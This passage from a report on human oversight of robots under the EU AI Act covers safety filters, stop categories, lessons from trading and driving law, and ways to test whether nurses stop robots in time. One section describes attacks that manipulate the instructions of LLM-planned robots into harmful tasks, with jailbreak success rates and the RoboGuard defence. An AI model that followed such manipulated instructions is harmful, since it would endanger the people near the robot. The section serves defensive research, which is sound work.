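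Filters have done best against simpler obstacles. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a poorly trained driving policy was tested in four simulated road scenarios. Without the filter, it averaged from 7 to 28.6 collisions, depending on the scenario. With the filter, it had none. Each scenario had only five 30-second runs, and the filter had to keep the car within road boundaries, not avoid unpredictable people. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tests filters that take their safety rules from written language. These filters reduced collisions, but collision rates stayed high on two tasks when the filters worked from camera images.

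### Stopping in a safe state

Article 14 requires, as appropriate and proportionate, that an overseer can bring a high-risk system to a halt in a safe state. Engineers classify stops according to IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from the manual of a maker of robot arms, describes three kinds:

- Category 0 cuts the power immediately.
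- Category 1 brings the robot to a controlled stop and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brings the robot to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

The electrical equipment maker Schneider Electric says that the choice of stop category depends on a risk assessment and on what the machine has to do. The sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* states that category 2 is not allowed for a shutdown in the event of danger. Category 2 leaves the power on, so a motor could start again if its controller failed. This is convenient when a robot has only paused to let someone pass, but a separate safety function should then check that the robot stays still.

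None of these categories guarantees a safe state. Categories 0 and 1 end with the power off, and category 2 ends with the robot standing still. For some robots, either result is dangerous.

| Robot | What can go wrong | A safer way to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital scanning arm | It freezes while pressing on a patient | Back away slightly, then lock the joints |
| Balancing humanoid | It loses power and falls on someone | Sit or kneel, then cut the power |
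| Drone | Its motors stop and it drops | Hover, land or fly to a clear area |
| Surgical robot | The instrument stays in moving tissue | Hold gently until a surgeon can withdraw it |

A drone that lost power 20 metres up would fall for about two seconds and hit the ground at about 20 metres per second, ignoring air resistance. With a surgical robot, even withdrawing the instrument automatically could cause harm, because the safe way out depends on what the instrument is holding or cutting. The surgeon needs some way to release the instrument by hand.

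An arm with brakes can stop even if all its software has failed, but a humanoid needs power and working balance software to stop safely by sitting down. If the balance software caused the emergency, the robot may have no safe way to stop. The designer can add a simpler backup controller, make the robot light enough that a fall does little damage, or keep people out of the area where it could fall.

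### A standard for robots that balance

According to a proposal for a new standard, published by the British manufacturing association MTA, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of mobility, and the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay upright and, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". These include two-legged robots, four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels.

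The standard was still a committee draft in mid-2026. Novanta, a components company that takes part in the work, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that development began in July 2025 and should take three years. On that schedule, it would finish at about the time the European Union's new AI requirements for machinery must apply. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the standard as a European one.

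Even when finished, the standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so a humanoid in a hospital or a home will need other rules. Part 1 also covers only the robot itself, and Part 2 will deal with how companies integrate it into a particular workplace. A humanoid that can kneel safely on an empty floor might not kneel safely in a narrow aisle full of boxes, so Part 2 could matter just as much as Part 1.

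### Stopping a robot from a distance

A remote stop adds network delay, during which the example arm travelled 10 centimetres in the earlier calculation. A lost connection is more serious, because the stop command never arrives.

Engineers can solve this by having the control station send a regular message that permits the robot to keep working. The robot stops by itself when the messages cease. If the example arm waits half a second for a missing message before it brakes, it can travel 65 centimetres after the last message it receives. A wait of 0.1 seconds cuts this to 25 centimetres, but brief radio interference will stop the arm more often. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 now refers to a separate standard on cableless control.

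A robot that loses its connection must also stop in a way that is safe for that kind of machine. A drone that switched off its motors would crash, so it has to hover, land or fly home without instructions. In the warehouse, a network failure could halt ten robots at once, and some might block an escape route, so people on the spot need a way to move them.

### Where guards fail

Guards often fail because they rely on wrong or outdated information about their surroundings. *VLSA* attributes most of its remaining collisions to perception errors, such as picking the wrong obstacle or underestimating its size. Agarwal found that a filter kept 82% of its benefit when an obstacle had moved 2.5 centimetres since the filter last located it, but only 28% when the obstacle had moved 5 centimetres.

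Better sensors would not prevent every collision. In one of Agarwal's tests, collisions fell only from 22.4% to 18.4% of runs when the filter received the obstacle's exact shape and movement. The filter does not guard the elbow or upper arm, and it only approximates how the rest of the arm will move. When it finds no permitted command, it lets the policy's original command through. This is acceptable in a laboratory test but a poor choice near people, because the filter stops protecting them in the most difficult situations.

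Average results can hide cases where a system guards the wrong object. In six of 624 runs, Agarwal's system misidentified the hazard and guarded something else, though the filter itself may have worked perfectly. Wilkinson and colleagues' system could make a similar mistake. It removes objects the robot is supposed to touch from its map of obstacles, because otherwise the filter would never let the robot pick them up. If it mistook a patient's hand for one of these objects, it could remove the hand from the map too.

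A robot can also do harm without breaking any limit. It might hand over the wrong medicine, or carry a pot of boiling water over a patient's bed slowly, at a safe distance from the patient and with very little force. None of the three guards would stop it, because they measure movement and contact, not what the robot is carrying or why.

Designers can add a rule about hot liquids once they have thought of it, but a nurse might recognise the danger immediately without having been told about it. Human supervision therefore adds protection against hazards the designers did not anticipate, which making the guard faster or more accurate would not do, provided the robot moves slowly enough for the nurse to stop it.

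### Deliberate attacks

An attacker may exploit these gaps by manipulating the instructions of a robot that runs on a language model, so that it misuses movements that are normally permitted. For example, the robot could drive to an emergency exit at an ordinary speed and block it. A speed cap would still limit how hard the robot could hit anyone, but it would not stop the robot from carrying out a harmful task.

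Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. These attempts include inputs designed to make a model err. A hospital visitor who manipulates the robot would clearly be a third party. It is less clear whether the provision covers staff who are allowed to use the robot. Either way, the provider must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse when assessing risks. For the warehouse robot, the Machinery Regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard.

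*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of a guard called RoboGuard on a wheeled robot with a language model as its planner. The planner refused nearly all direct requests for harmful actions, but its built-in refusals usually failed when the instructions were manipulated, and it accepted 92.3% of the harmful tasks in simulation. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, and the robot still completed all the safe tasks. On a real robot, RoboGuard cut the success rate of such attacks from 100% to zero across 35 harmful tasks.

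RoboGuard works in two steps. A second language model, which is never given the user's instructions, uses general safety rules and a map of the robot's surroundings to write precise constraints, such as not entering an area where there is a person. A conventional program then checks the robot's plan against these constraints and blocks the plan if it breaks them. This check is provably correct, but the constraints may be incomplete. In some tests, for instance, RoboGuard had to identify a hammer as a possible weapon.

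The guard was not fully independent of the planner. Both used GPT-4o and the same map, so a corrupted map could mislead both. Attacks succeeded somewhat more often, in 5.2% of cases, when the attacker could see the guard's internal workings. GPT-4o is an old model, so these exact rates are weak evidence about current robots, but the case for keeping the user's instructions away from the guard does not depend on the model.

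*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, also favours separating the safety check from the planner, so that both are less likely to make the same mistake. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) proposes checking a task before the robot starts and monitoring the task as it runs. These checks complement the guards on movement. A language-based guard may flag blocking an exit as dangerous, while a speed limit in a separate controller still works even if an attacker has fooled every language model in the robot.

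The stop control needs the same independence. If a nurse's stop command has to pass through the language model that an attacker has manipulated, the robot may not stop. A button wired to a separate safety controller avoids this problem. The nurse also needs a way to notice the attack without relying on the robot's status display, which may show that everything is normal while the robot moves at an ordinary speed towards the wrong patient.

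## How do other laws treat machines faster than their supervisors?

The laws on automated trading and automated driving let machines act without a person approving each action. They require limits that people set beforehand, automatic responses where people are too slow, and someone who answers alerts or requests. Some of these duties have time limits in seconds, which Article 14 lacks. A rule for robots could borrow much of this structure but few of the numbers.

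### Algorithmic trading

In algorithmic trading, a computer program chooses details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, covers firms that trade this way. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) lists the controls they need.

People make the first decisions before trading starts. Someone designated by senior management must authorise each new algorithm that leads to orders, and each substantial update to one. The firm must also limit how many financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and how many trading venues it uses.

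Automatic checks then apply to every order before it reaches the market. Price collars block orders outside a set price range, and other limits cap the size of an order and the number of messages the firm sends. A throttle counts how often a strategy has run and disables the system after a set number of runs. Only a designated member of staff can switch the system back on. If a check blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, risk managers must verify it and a designated person must authorise it. The law therefore requires human approval for an individual order only if a check has blocked it.

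The trader in charge of a trading algorithm and an independent risk control function must both monitor it in real time. Their software has to raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. A parallel EU regulation for trading venues explains that alerts must be as close to instant as technology allows to be effective.

The five-second limit applies only to the software. Staff must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must act "as soon as possible" after an alert. This law is much more exact than Article 14, but it also sets no specific time limit for the human response.

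The firm also needs a "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue. This function cannot undo a completed trade. The closest robot equivalent would be discarding the rest of a chunk of motion, which by itself does not brake an arm that is already moving. The firm must also be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading, a condition that resembles the safe state in Article 14.

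Once a year, the firm must assess its algorithms, controls and lines of responsibility, and fix any problems it finds. Senior management must approve the resulting report. As part of the assessment, the firm tests its systems with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. It must also record who made each software change and who approved it.

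A firm that buys its trading software remains fully responsible for complying with these rules. The European Commission thus places the main duties on the user of the algorithm, whereas Article 14 places them on the provider. The hospital with the scanning robot therefore has lighter duties than a trading firm would.

### What went wrong at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of an automated system that sent its orders to the market. The system ran for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes the failure. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

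Knight had installed new software on the system's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. Old code on that server, which Knight had stopped using in 2003, could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. It turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, at roughly 1,500 trades a second, a faster rate than the commands in the example robot's joint loop.

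When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account, but the account held positions from several sources and they could not quickly tell where this one came from. Their monitoring tool raised no alerts, did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to those servers too.

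The SEC found several controls missing:

- Nothing compared the orders leaving the system with the orders that had entered it.
- No limit on the firm's total exposure blocked new orders automatically. The account in question had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced it.
- No written procedure required a second technician to check the installation.
- Staff had no guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

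Before the market opened, Knight's computers had also sent staff 97 e-mails that pointed to the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The firm agreed to pay $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule.

Most of Knight's checks on erroneous orders came before the faulty system, not between it and the market. A robot's guard has the same weakness if it checks the instructions that go into the policy but not the commands that come out. The European limits on messages and repeated executions would probably have stopped Knight's system much sooner if the firm had placed them between the system and the market.

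The episode also shows that time alone does not make supervision work. The staff had forty-five minutes to intervene, far longer than anyone has beside a robot arm, but they spent it diagnosing the problem. A nurse or warehouse supervisor needs clear instructions to stop the robot first and look for the cause afterwards.

Knight's staff reviewed the firm's controls for compliance in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the American rule. But the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, without considering what would happen if the order system itself malfunctioned. The annual self-assessment in the European rules could fail in the same way.

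### How a car asks its driver to take over

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 kilometres per hour. They may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. While such a system is active, it does the driving. When it can't continue, it issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over, and then follows a timetable:

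1. It warns the driver with a visual signal and with a sound, a vibration or both.
2. After four seconds at most, it makes the warning more urgent.
3. It keeps driving for at least ten seconds from the start of the request.
4. If the driver still has not responded, it begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre. It switches on the hazard lights, slows down and stops in the safest place it can reach. The car then stays there until someone moves it manually.

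After a severe failure, the system may begin the manoeuvre at once. The ten-second deadline is well above the 2.7 seconds that drivers averaged in takeover experiments, and if a driver misses it, the car should stop without crashing.

The request does not help in an emergency. At 130 kilometres per hour, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres if it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, the usual maximum for the manoeuvre. The regulation requires a sensor range of only 150 metres at that speed. A driver who took ten seconds to respond to a blocked lane would be too late, so the system has to stop for the obstacle by itself. It needs 130 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared.

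The regulation is just as exact about another car that cuts in ahead at a lower, steady speed. If its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision whenever

*time to collision > v ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s*

Here v is the difference in speed between the two cars. The first term is the minimum time to collision that lets the system lose that difference by braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds presumably allow for the delay before the brakes take effect. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, less than half the average takeover time.

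The driver must remain able to take over but doesn't have to watch the road constantly, which is a more realistic requirement than hours of close attention. The car has to check that the driver is available. It issues a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt. It must also have detected at least two signs of an available driver, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it warns the driver and, unless the driver reacts, issues a transition demand within 15 seconds.

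Drivers can normally override the system by steering or braking, but the United Nations rules let the car reduce or suppress a driver's input if it detects that the input would cause an imminent collision. A similar exception for robots would be hard to reconcile with the power to override in Article 14, and it should never apply to a stop button.

### From the driver's seat to the control room

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. The Act requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle from outside and approve certain manoeuvres. If a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid white line, the vehicle must stop in a minimal-risk condition, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough data to judge it. The vehicle then waits while the supervisor makes that one decision.

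The supervisor need not watch each vehicle continuously but must respond promptly when one signals that it needs a decision, has a fault or has put itself in a minimal-risk condition. The Act sets no time limit in seconds, which makes sense because a vehicle that has already stopped safely can usually wait, unlike a car at motorway speed. The German supervisor has slightly more power than the supervisor under the Machinery Regulation, who cannot approve manoeuvres.

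Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, some self-driving vehicles have a "user-in-charge", who sits where they could drive and must respond to a transition demand. Vehicles that don't need a user-in-charge have a licensed operator instead. Under the Act, self-driving vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

### Who is liable while the system drives

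Regulation 157 covers vehicle approval and leaves liability to national law. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, a British government page, the system performs the driving task "instead of the driver" while it is active. The 2024 Act therefore protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for how the vehicle drives itself, but this protection ends if the user does not take over within the time allowed by a transition demand. The user remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance.

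Different rules govern compensation. An earlier British law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer pay the victim when an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable to victims even if the keeper was not at fault. A driver or technical supervisor who neglects their duties may also be liable.

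These rules reduce the risk that a supervisor is blamed for something nobody could have prevented. They limit the supervisor's duty to requests there is time to answer, and they let victims be compensated without first proving who was at fault. Separating compensation from blame in the same way would help a nurse who had half a second to stop a robot arm.

### The UN's global rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global rules for systems that do all of the driving, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are in two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, because each belongs to a separate international agreement.

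Regulation 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of countries object. They have six months to do so under a notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had predicted that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too optimistic for this regulation.

The new rules rely less on fixed timings and more on a safety case, a documented argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News reports that the system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must have an audited process for managing safety, monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, and equip them to record safety data.

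Governments are still working on the details of the new rules. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a road safety group have proposed that when there is too little time for a handover, the system must bring itself to a minimal-risk condition instead of handing control to the user. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists this proposal and a plan for at least two rounds of amendments to the rules.

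### The rules side by side

| | Algorithmic trading (EU) | Lane-keeping car (UN Regulation 157) | Driverless vehicle (Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people fix beforehand | Limits on prices, orders, positions and venues | Type of road, top speed and situations that trigger a request | Approved operating area |
| What the machine does by itself | Blocks orders outside the limits, disables repeated strategies and raises alerts within 5 seconds | Drives, avoids collisions, and stops if the driver does not respond | Drives, stops in a minimal-risk condition and proposes manoeuvres |
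| What the person does, and how fast | Monitors in real time and acts "as soon as possible" | Stays available and takes over, normally within at least 10 seconds | Answers the vehicle's signals promptly, with no limit in seconds |
| What the records contain | Orders, trades, software changes and who approved them | Activations, requests, overrides, emergency manoeuvres and collisions | Supervisor's interventions, accidents, near-accidents and faults |

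Trading rules still require someone to watch throughout trading hours. Under the two driving regimes, the person mainly waits for a request. The law can allow this because the vehicle must reach a safe stop even if nobody answers.

### How well the comparison fits robots

Delay is more tolerable in trading because the losses are financial. If Knight had stopped its system after five seconds, it would have made only about 0.2% of the erroneous trades, assuming a steady pace. The firm could have absorbed that loss or compensated anyone it harmed. An alert within five seconds could come long after the example robot's arm had hit a nearby picker, and compensation wouldn't undo the injury. Such an alert would suit slower problems, like a robot starting to deliver boxes to the wrong aisle.

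Driving is closer to robotics because cars also have physical bodies and need distance to stop. But roads have markings, traffic rules and licensed drivers, and Regulation 157 excludes the people hardest to predict. A regulator can compare a car's driving with that of a competent and careful driver, and the regulation includes models of how such a driver would react. Nobody has an equivalent description of how a competent person moves around an unfamiliar kitchen while a child plays on the floor.

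A warehouse falls in between. Its owner can mark lanes, give pickers right of way and train everyone who enters, which amounts to something like a private road code. A hospital can do the same in its corridors but not at the bedside.

A car on a motorway has to keep moving while it waits for its driver, because stopping in the lane is dangerous. Most robot arms can stop within a fraction of a second, so a rule for robots could require the robot to stop before it signals for human help, unless standing still is dangerous.

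A rule on this model might require the hospital robot's arm to stop whenever it meets a situation outside its limits, and to alert the nurse within a stated time. If nobody answered before a second deadline, the arm would back away from the patient and lock its joints. After several such stops, the robot would disable itself, as a trading system does, until a named member of staff had checked it. The robot would also confirm at intervals that a nurse was within reach of the stop button. This check would involve some monitoring of staff, so a button that the nurse must keep holding down may be better for short scans.

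The records would need to be more precise than a car's. Regulation 157 allows recorded event times to be off by up to a second in either direction. That is precise enough to show whether a driver ignored a ten-second request, but not whether a nurse had half a second or a second and a half to stop the arm.

The time limits would also have to differ between kinds of robot. Ten seconds may be reasonable for a robot that has lost its way in a corridor, but not for one pressing on a patient's chest. Article 14 covers everything from recruitment software to surgical robots, so a single figure in the article would make little sense. MiFID II likewise leaves details such as the five-second limit to the Commission's delegated regulation. The European standards on human oversight could set times for particular kinds of robot, and for machinery the Commission could include them in the delegated acts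 due by August 2028.

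## How could anyone test whether the oversight works?

A hospital can test human oversight by deliberately making its robot malfunction at moments the supervising nurse doesn't expect, and recording whether the nurse stops it in time. The AI Act requires oversight to be effective but doesn't prescribe this or any other test. A manufacturer could therefore fit a stop button, and a hospital could train someone to press it, without either learning whether that person would press it soon enough.

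### Checklists and experiments

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) expect compliance tests to fall somewhere between a simple checklist and a full experiment. A checklist turns Article 14 into items an auditor can tick, such as whether the overseer has been made aware of automation bias, whether they have had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button.

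An auditor could complete such a list for the hospital robot in an afternoon. Each tick would show that a precondition for oversight exists, but the robot would still pass if its button were out of reach from the far side of the bed. The auditor could add an item about reach, then others about the nurse's skills and how long a nurse may watch the robot without a break. As Langer and colleagues point out, the possible items are endless. It is also unclear how often an auditor should repeat the audit.

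In an experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions that should be overridden. Researchers can also compare two designs, such as two ways of explaining the system's output. Experiments give direct evidence of effectiveness, but they require people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a result from one hospital ward may not hold in another. The experiment may also need to be repeated after a software update or a change of staff.

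Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and experiments, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. They leave the details to future standards. For a robot that can injure someone within about a second, a checklist nearly always won't establish whether the oversight works, because no training certificate shows how quickly a tired nurse reacts.

Robots are easier to test than many other high-risk systems in one respect. An auditor can measure whether the arm stopped before it reached the patient, whereas an auditor of recruitment software has to decide what a fair outcome would have been, and definitions of fairness conflict. It is still hard to tell whether the nurse understands the robot's limitations or is aware of automation bias.

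Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept reasons that somebody thought of afterwards. The hospital can guard against this by writing down its pass mark before the test.

### How well people catch errors

The closest evidence on robots comes from people using one, not from overseers assigned by an employer. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) describes how people outside the laboratory reacted to the errors of a robot that handled coffee pods. They reacted to 97.67% of the errors, but took 18.81 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 36.56 seconds, so some reactions came far later. In 18.81 seconds, the hospital robot's arm would travel 1.5 metres even at 8 centimetres per second.

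The percentages are consistent with a set of only 43 errors, and dropping a coffee pod is not an emergency, so the delay is poor evidence of how fast a nurse would press a stop button. But it does show that a test needs to measure time, because these people would have scored almost full marks on a test that counted only how many errors they noticed.

Repeated errors led people to physically step in to help the robot in 69.23% of interactions and to disengage in 46.15%, for instance by looking at a phone or walking away. Both responses would be a problem at a bedside. A nurse who reaches in to straighten the scanning head puts a hand in the path of an arm that may start moving again, so a test should also record how people intervene.

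*Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) offers a design that a hospital could copy. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two versions of a robot that differed only in how they detected errors. One version learned of its errors only when people reported them, which measures how people perform unaided. The other also picked up people's involuntary reactions. The researchers could therefore attribute any difference in results to the method of detection. A hospital could similarly give half its nurses a display of the arm's planned path and compare their stopping times with those of the other half. A camera pointed at the nurse's face could also help show whether a nurse who stopped the arm late had noticed the fault late or had noticed it early and hesitated.

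There is more evidence on software that makes or supports decisions. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of over a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in tasks that involved creating something. Adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better than the person, but otherwise the combination did better than either alone.

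Overseers can still be useful. A nurse is much better than the robot at seeing that a patient is in pain, so intervening for that reason may do good. Intervening to correct the robot's path may do harm, because the robot is much better at holding a steady path. Given this finding, the hospital should compare how often the robot would hurt someone with its guards alone and how often it would with a nurse overseeing it as well.

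Wilson and colleagues also quote Ben Green's 2022 review of policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argued that these policies assume, without examination, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He also argued that they let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid accountability for the harm by pointing to the person who was supposed to check it. Green was writing about public administration, where nobody has to act within a second, so human oversight of robots that act in milliseconds should not be assumed to work.

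### Humanwashing

Wilson and colleagues call it "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, when a company or commentator mentions a human in the loop to make a system look safe without showing what the human achieves. They blame part of the problem on the phrase "in the loop", which has two meanings that are easily confused. A friend who keeps you in the loop only gives you information, whereas an engineer's control loop sends instructions back to a machine.

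This criticism applies only partly to robots. The paper reproduces an early diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and colleagues, in which a person supervises a robot's own loop of sensors and motors, and accepts it as a real case of a human in the loop. It criticizes decision systems, such as software that sorts applications, that have no such return path. But a robot company can humanwash too, for example by advertising "full human oversight" of an arm moving at 1 metre per second. The circuit is real, but the person would press the button too late.

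The paper proposes describing the human's role in more detail instead of giving it a new label. The description would cover who is involved, where they are, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any meaningful effect. Wilson and colleagues plan to survey people who are expected to check AI systems and to observe them at work. The survey would cover, among other things, how often they override the system and how often they go along with it. Wilson and colleagues advise readers who come across the phrase to ask what effect the human has and what evidence supports it.

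These are good questions for a hospital to ask a manufacturer, but observation is of limited use when faults are rare. If the arm goes badly wrong once a year, a researcher could watch a ward for a month without seeing a nurse intervene. The record of interventions would be the same whether or not the nurses were supervising the arm well.

### What the draft standards cover

A harmonised standard could settle much of this by setting response times or test methods, but Europe doesn't have one yet. The Spanish AI supervisory agency AESIA (2025) issued its own oversight guideline in December 2025 to fill the gap. At that time, the European draft prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight together. The standards bodies have since split the draft. By May 2026, Part 1 covered only logging, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Transparency is now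 in Part 2 and human oversight in Part 3, and all three parts were still under development in July, according to a Luxembourg government list, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026).

DIN, the German standards body, published the draft of Part 3 on 7 August 2026 and invited comments until 7 October. The table of contents in its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes clauses on "Reaction timeframe", "Testing for automation bias" and "Safe state transition".

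The draft probably doesn't set a reaction time in seconds for robots. Its clause on reaction time is short enough that the next two clauses start on the same page, and the only table listed matches the standard to the Act. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes the document as not specific to any sector, so the draft more likely leaves the provider to work out the time for each risk. The clause on testing for automation bias is less than a page long, so it has little room for a detailed procedure.

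Another clause is headed "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", so the drafters expect some systems to be too fast for a person to stop. The draft also distinguishes continuous monitoring from intervention after an alert and from retrospective review. Depending on its wording, the infeasibility clause could make providers justify their reliance on guards or let them avoid real-time human intervention too easily. Even a lenient clause could not override Article 14, because following a standard only creates a presumption that a provider has complied with the law.

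The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, is titled "Guidance for human oversight of AI systems". DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists a draft that was open for comment until 16 February 2026, and the Luxembourg list still showed it as under development in July. As guidance, the standard can recommend a response time or a test method but is unlikely to require one.

In *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, expected the European standard to provide structured methods for turning the legal duties into engineering and governance measures, but the first edition may not do so. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that lets the standards bodies skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well and deal with the comments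 in the next version. If Part 3 takes this route, a test method requested in 2026 may not appear until the second edition.

### Inserting faults into ordinary shifts

Until a standard prescribes a test, a hospital and a manufacturer can design their own. Engineers load a set of realistic faults into the robot and trigger them at random times during ordinary shifts. The nurse knows that the tests happen but not when.

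The test faults must be rare, because a nurse who meets ten an hour will expect another. One per shift is a reasonable compromise, although it still makes the oversight look better than it is if real faults come once a year. The timing should vary across the whole shift, including the last hour.

The hospital can't run the test on unsuspecting patients, but volunteers could take the place of some patients on the day's list, with a separate guard ready to stop the arm if the nurse does not. Engineers could start the arm 15 centimetres from the volunteer instead of 10, but give the nurse the same deadline as at 10. If the nurse misses it, the guard still has time to halt the arm about 5 centimetres from the skin.

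Each fault needs its own deadline, based on the intervention window. Between the button press and a full stop, the arm travels as far as it would in 0.25 seconds at full speed, so the nurse has to press the button at least 0.25 seconds before the arm would arrive.

| Inserted fault | First visible sign | Latest useful press |
|---|---|---|
| Arm heads for the patient from 10 cm away at 8 cm/s | Arm leaves the path shown on the display | 1.0 s |
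| Arm heads for a drip stand 50 cm away at 8 cm/s | Arm leaves the path shown on the display | 6.0 s |
| Robot loads the scan for a different patient | Name on the screen differs from the wristband | When the arm starts to approach, perhaps 20 s |

The hospital then measures the share of faults the nurse noticed, the time from the first visible sign to the intervention, and the share of faults the nurse stopped within the window. The last figure matters most for safety. The other two help explain it, since a nurse may stop a fault late because they were looking away or because they saw it and weren't sure.

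The average reaction time can meet the deadline even when some individual reactions miss it. In the Japanese experiment of 1984, people whom a robot arm surprised pressed stop after 0.53 seconds on average, well within the one-second deadline. The published spread implies a standard deviation of about 0.45 seconds. If the times followed a bell curve, about 15% of them would have exceeded one second, and in each of those cases the arm would have touched the patient. Lowering the speed cap from 8 to 6 centimetres per second would extend the deadline to 1.42 seconds and cut the share of late reactions to about 2%. A hospital that ran the test might well decide that its original cap was too high.

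### Needless stops

A nurse who pressed the button every few seconds would pass any test that counted only dangerous faults. The hospital therefore has to count needless stops as well. Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure of how well a person can tell a fault from normal running:

*d′ = z(share of faults stopped) − z(share of normal scans stopped)*

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Suppose nurses stop 90% of faults and 1% of normal scans at the start of a shift, but 75% of faults and 0.17% of normal scans at the end. Over a full shift of 480 scans, the early rate would produce about five needless stops and the late rate fewer than one. Because d′ is 3.6 in both cases, the nurses can still recognise a fault just as well at the end of the shift, but they require stronger evidence before they stop a scan.

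The remedy depends on whether d′ falls. If it stays the same, the hospital can make needless stops less disruptive, for example by letting the robot resume a scan where it left off. If it falls, the nurses are becoming less able to see the fault, and they need shorter periods of watching or a better view of the arm.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose nurses stop the arm in time in all 60 trials. This is encouraging, but it does not show that they always would. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

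*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

For 60 trials, this gives 4.9%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials, which gives 5%.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that the result cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a ward tests one fault per shift and one shift a day, 60 trials take 60 days and 300 take most of a year. Showing that nurses fail less than once in a thousand times would take more than eight years. Nobody will run a test that long, so for hazards that could kill, the evidence has to come mainly from testing slower movement or guards, which engineers can do thousands of times on a bench.

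A 5% failure rate matters more when the robot needs stopping often. If a dangerous fault occurs once in ten shifts and the nurse misses one fault in twenty, a patient gets hurt about once in 200 shifts unless a guard prevents it. If the fault occurs once in 10,000 shifts, the same nurse would miss one about every 200,000 shifts.

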